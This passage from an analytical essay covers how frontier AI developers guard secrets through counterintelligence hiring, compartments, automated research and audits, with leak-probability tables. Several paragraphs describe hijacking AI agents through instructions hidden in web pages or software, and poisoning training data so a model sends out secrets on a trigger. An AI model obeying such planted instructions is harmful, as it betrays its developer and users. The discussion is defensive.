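The last column shows how much the leader's own discoveries could slow before the compartments left it worse off. A leader that publishes and sells a lot should accept much less delay, because rivals learn most of its secrets anyway. The true limits are lower if compartments also delay the leader's use of public ideas. Still, the figures suggest that a secretive leader could gain from fairly disruptive security, provided the security halves the losses.

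### What the companies have done

Frontier developers have recently begun hiring people to catch spies. As Ma reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026), Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine in 2025. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. Both companies were growing quickly, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, but a former Secret Service agent told Reuters that there are now too few experienced people to meet demand.

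Some of the recruits and advisers come from intelligence agencies. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Anthropic appointed David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, to its national security advisory council in 2025. OpenAI has also raised its requirements for investigators. In early 2024 it asked for three years' experience for an insider-risk job, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on the hiring. It now requires eight years' experience and a US security clearance for a senior version of the job.

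The companies are also closing off parts of their offices. Constantin, summarizing a Financial Times investigation, writes that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" and keeps its private meeting rooms apart from those open to visitors. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic says it vets its staff strictly and monitors them for insider risk.

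These measures mostly fit RAND's level 3, with some physical separation that is closer to level 4. There is no public evidence that any developer requires clearances for all its important research or confines each researcher to one compartment. Outsiders know about the measures mainly from job advertisements, company statements and anonymous sources, which are better evidence of what a company is trying to do than of how well the measures work.

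Toner told the Senate that any serious effort to guard against insider threats needs intensive vetting and monitoring, which state employment law may discourage, and she asked Congress to consider removing such barriers. She also warned against measures aimed at immigrants in general, because foreign researchers contribute so much to American AI. RAND's level 5 would limit the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country, with no routine access for foreign staff. This might help a developer keep its secrets longer, but it would leave fewer people to make new discoveries.

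Compartments also do little to limit what top executives know, because they need to know what every team is doing. In November 2026 Jensen Huang lost his job as chief executive of the chip company Nvidia after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. According to Ma, Nvidia's board doesn't think any secrets were compromised, and China denies spying. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time a security officer raises concerns about a relationship, the executive may be unwilling to listen.

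### Fewer people who know

Developers can also reduce the number of people who know a secret by automating research. If AI agents write the code, run the experiments and analyze the results, a developer can keep a technique from most of its staff without stopping their work.

If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the expected number of leaks is about 5 a year when 500 people know it and 0.2 when 20 do. The AI agents doing the research add to the risk of leaks through hacking, accidents or deception.

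| People who know | Rate from agents, per year | Chance that the secret gets out within a year | Average life of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 99% | 2.4 months |
| 20 | 0 | 18% | 5 years |
| 20 | 0.2 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| 20 | 1.0 | 70% | 10 months |
| 20 | 4.8 | 99% | 2.4 months |

The benefit of automation disappears once agents expose the secret at a rate of 4.8 a year. That threshold is probably too high, because it is based on a 1% risk per person. At that risk, a secret known to 500 people would last less than three months, whereas the gap between developers is consistent with an average of about a year. A risk of 0.2% per person would match that average and lower the threshold to 0.96 a year.

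If spies concentrate on the 20 people who still know the secret and raise each person's annual risk of leaking it from 1% to 5%, the secret lasts about one year instead of five, even if nothing leaks through the AI agents.

### What agents do to a secret

In some ways, secrets are safer with an agent than with an engineer. A rival can't hire the agent, and it doesn't socialize with people from other companies. The developer can also erase its working memory after each task. In Dr. Chen's case, the company could let an agent read both Alpine's recipe and Summit's data, ask it which data to collect next, and then erase what it had read. The two teams would benefit from combining their knowledge without any person seeing both halves. The answer might still give away part of the recipe, but using agents this way could recover some of what the company loses by compartmentalizing.

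Agents can also expose secrets that a company has compartmentalized. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to most of a company's code might reveal a secret to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. Dr. Chen might ask such an assistant why the latest model was so cheap to train and receive the full training recipe. Outsiders could exploit agents by hiding instructions in a web page or free software that an agent reads. They could also plant material in a model's training data that makes it collect or send out secrets when it meets a certain trigger. Security staff at frontier developers told RAND that they were increasingly worried about both assistants that reveal too much and poisoned training data.

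A company can limit each agent to the files its user may see, but an agent, like Dr. Chen, is a less useful researcher when it has less information.

The number of agents matters less than the number of different systems behind them. Ten thousand copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a trick that deceives one will probably deceive the rest. An indiscreet engineer usually gives away only the few techniques she knows, but someone who hijacks an agent with access to everything could take all of the leader's secrets in a day. If this happened once every five years on average, it would add 0.2 a year to the rate for every secret at once, as in the third row of the table.

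Agents also write down things that people keep in their heads. When an engineer changes a setting because the training run "looks wrong", she may leave no record of her reasons. An agent doing the same job usually produces a log of what it noticed, what it tried and which attempts failed. Soviet and British bomb designers had to rebuild this kind of tacit knowledge for themselves, but a thief could get much of it by copying an agent's logs. The developer could delete the logs, but would then have trouble checking what its agents had done.

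AI can also help developers guard secrets. When OpenAI found the hidden recorder in its conference room, it used its own models to identify the device and the employee who had planted it, according to a company statement quoted by ABC News. The criminal complaint says the employee had also repeatedly used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. An AI monitor that read such records every day might have noticed him earlier, but it might also have flagged the many innocent employees who look up meeting rooms.

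Like the law, such monitoring works better against copied files than against what an engineer remembers. A monitor that reads every compartment's records is also an attractive target for attackers, because it has access that the company denies to almost all its staff.

### How much research still needs people

For now, developers can't cut the number of people who know a secret from 500 to 20. Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October alongside the model. Decrypt reported that, by the company's figures, AI wrote most of the production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind also found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

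If the number of people who know a secret fell by the same 12% as the other code changes, it would drop from 500 to 440. At a 1% risk per person, agents would cancel out the benefit if they exposed the secret at a rate of 0.6 a year, instead of 4.8. Code changes are a crude guide to who knows what, since the same engineer may review hundreds of them. Still, on these figures, developers appear to be taking on the risks of agents well before they get much of the benefit.

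Even when AI agents write the code for a secret technique, people may still need to review it, and reviewers generally learn the technique. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made programmers more productive, but colleagues had to check the results, which offset part of the gain. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. These were ordinary software companies, and a frontier developer may have better agents and fewer routine checks.

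Automated research may be quickly changing who knows a developer's secrets. In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's role in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent progress. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepMind's AI systems now help design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), agents control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. To use that computing power well, an agent has to know which experiments look promising, and this is among the most valuable things a rival could learn.

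Kavukcuoglu's account is hard to reconcile with the October figures, which covered an earlier model and showed no sign of faster progress. It is also an executive's description of a successful product. In both accounts, people remain involved, and Kavukcuoglu said they would continue to oversee the process.

### Secrecy and the public

The measures that keep secrets from rivals can also hide dangers from the public. The leak calculation applies to warnings too. Suppose a developer hides evidence that a model is dangerous, and each employee who knows has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it within a year is about 99% if 500 employees know, but only 18% if 20 know. Strict compartments make a warning even less likely, because an employee who sees only one part of a project may not recognize the danger. Dangers are also harder to discover when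 a model stays inside the company, where outside researchers can't test it.

Toner replied to this objection in the same testimony in which she asked for better protection of trade secrets. She argued that the information the public most needs overlaps very little with what a competitor would want. The public needs to know what models can do in dangerous areas such as cyberattacks, what goals developers train them to pursue, and why developers think their precautions are sufficient. A competitor would rather have the model's architecture, training recipe and data.

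The two kinds of information can also go to different people. Toner suggests publishing what is harmless, giving test results on subjects such as biological weapons to the government, and letting independent auditors examine sensitive material inside the company under a confidentiality agreement. She points out that spies may already be able to reach the secrets on company computers, so the risk of sharing them should be compared with that existing risk, not with perfect safety.

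Auditors would add little to the risk of a leak. If 20 employees know a secret and three auditors join them, each with a 1% chance of leaking it per year, the secret's average life falls from five years to about four years and four months. If 500 employees know it, adding three auditors shortens its average life by less than 1%.

Toner also wants Congress to protect employees who report risks. Existing whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, but a developer can do something dangerous without breaking a law. Protecting these employees is compatible with tight security, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include it in their level 2. An employee who can safely report a danger to the authorities has less reason to give documents to a journalist, who might publish technical details along with the warning.

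Her argument is weakest for one item on her list, how far AI is automating AI research. Outsiders need this information to judge whether progress is about to accelerate beyond anyone's control. But a rival that learns a certain kind of automation works also learns where to invest. Anthropic evidently saw this conflict when it redacted much of METR's evidence on the subject.

Some figures would inform the public without helping rivals much. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how far automation has gone, whether it speeds up safety research as much as other research, and whether people can still oversee the work. They argue that current data, mainly scores on capability tests, may not reflect how much developers really automate. DeepMind's 88% is more useful. It reveals a good deal about how much the company still depends on people, and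 a competitor can't build anything with it.
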